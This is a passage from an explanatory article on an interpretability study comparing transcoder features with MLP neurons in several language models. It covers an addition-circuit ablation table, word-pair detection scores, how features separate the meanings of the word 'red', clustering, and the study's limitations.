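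The second case was addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons that compute the sum. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder features that write into the same small subspace. They found 87 in the larger of two dictionaries from the public Llama Scope collection. Of these, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched one only loosely. The table shows the effect of subtracting each group's contribution from the layer's output.

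| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 loosely matched features | No noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features hurts addition almost as much as removing the neurons. When only the 63 closely matched features are removed, the model still gets three quarters of the sums right, and removing the other 24 as well lowers accuracy by another 45 percentage points. The loosely matched features seem to contain part of the neurons' contribution, enough to keep addition working without the closer matches. These figures don't fully support Shabalin and Piotrowski's explanation, which attributes the damage to the 63 closely matched features and treats the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training.

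### Word pairs and the colour red

Single dictionary features represented common pairs of words, such as "social security", better than single neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, using texts that lacked one of the two words as counterexamples. In the first layer, the best single neuron for each pair had an average AUC of 0.891, and the best transcoder feature had 0.988. With eight units per pair, the gap almost disappeared, with neurons at 0.991 and transcoder features at 0.996.

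The text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features but for none of the neurons. The neurons responded to the pair, but more strongly to something else. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that several mixed neurons can together identify a word pair that none of them can identify alone.

How well a dictionary does this depends on its training. In Qwen 3 4B, 21.7% of one transcoder's features passed the same check, compared with only 2.6% for an ordinary top-k transcoder, although the two had the same AUC. It is also unclear whether the model treats word pairs as units. A dictionary that must use few features per token benefits from having a feature for a common pair even if the MLP has none, much like the repeated point in Olah's example.

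A smaller example shows how a dictionary can separate a neuron's meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word "красное" ("red"), three mixed neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the last to similar-looking words such as "red" and "ted". A top-k transcoder has two features whose strongest activations are all on "red", and their output weights are roughly weighted sums of a few neurons. For one of them, the sum is

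0.68 × "red or transparent" + 0.38 × "colours" + smaller amounts of two other neurons

This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature identifies red by combining neurons whose only shared meaning is red, as the two-neuron layer in the first section does for C. Anyone reading the graph would understand "red" more easily than three mixed neurons. But Gemma Scope's transcoder did not separate the first neuron's meanings, and its feature for that neuron also responds to both "red" and "transparent".

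Clustering can also separate such meanings without a dictionary. For 50 neurons in the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski used k-means to group the texts that activate each neuron by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model could tell two groups apart in 93% of trials, the same rate as for groups based on a top-k transcoder's features and slightly higher than for groups based on Gemma Scope's.

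Dictionaries probably add the most in early layers, where fewer features match neurons. In the first third of the layers, neuron features make up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs, and their share usually falls when the researchers keep only the most influential nodes. In the last third, the share is at least 40% in almost every transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

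### Untested models and imperfect students

The main results cover dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. The study measured interpretability only with automated tests. The experiments on training runs mostly used one layer of Gemma 3 4B and two starting seeds. They also covered only strong activations, although weaker ones might also matter.

A neuron may also lack a matching feature because the transcoder's training was imperfect, whether or not the neuron has a clear meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to imitate an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. Even with the same design and number of neurons, the new MLP reproduced only 73% of the original neurons by the 0.7 rule. With half as many neurons, it reproduced 28%. The neurons it missed mostly had weak activations.

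Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small MLPs per layer and use only a few of them on each token, may need a different approach. One such layer in Qwen 3.5 has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has almost enough to assign one to each sign of each neuron. But the transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained represented only 26% of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, another mixture-of-experts model, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the target word pair in 20% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the dense models.
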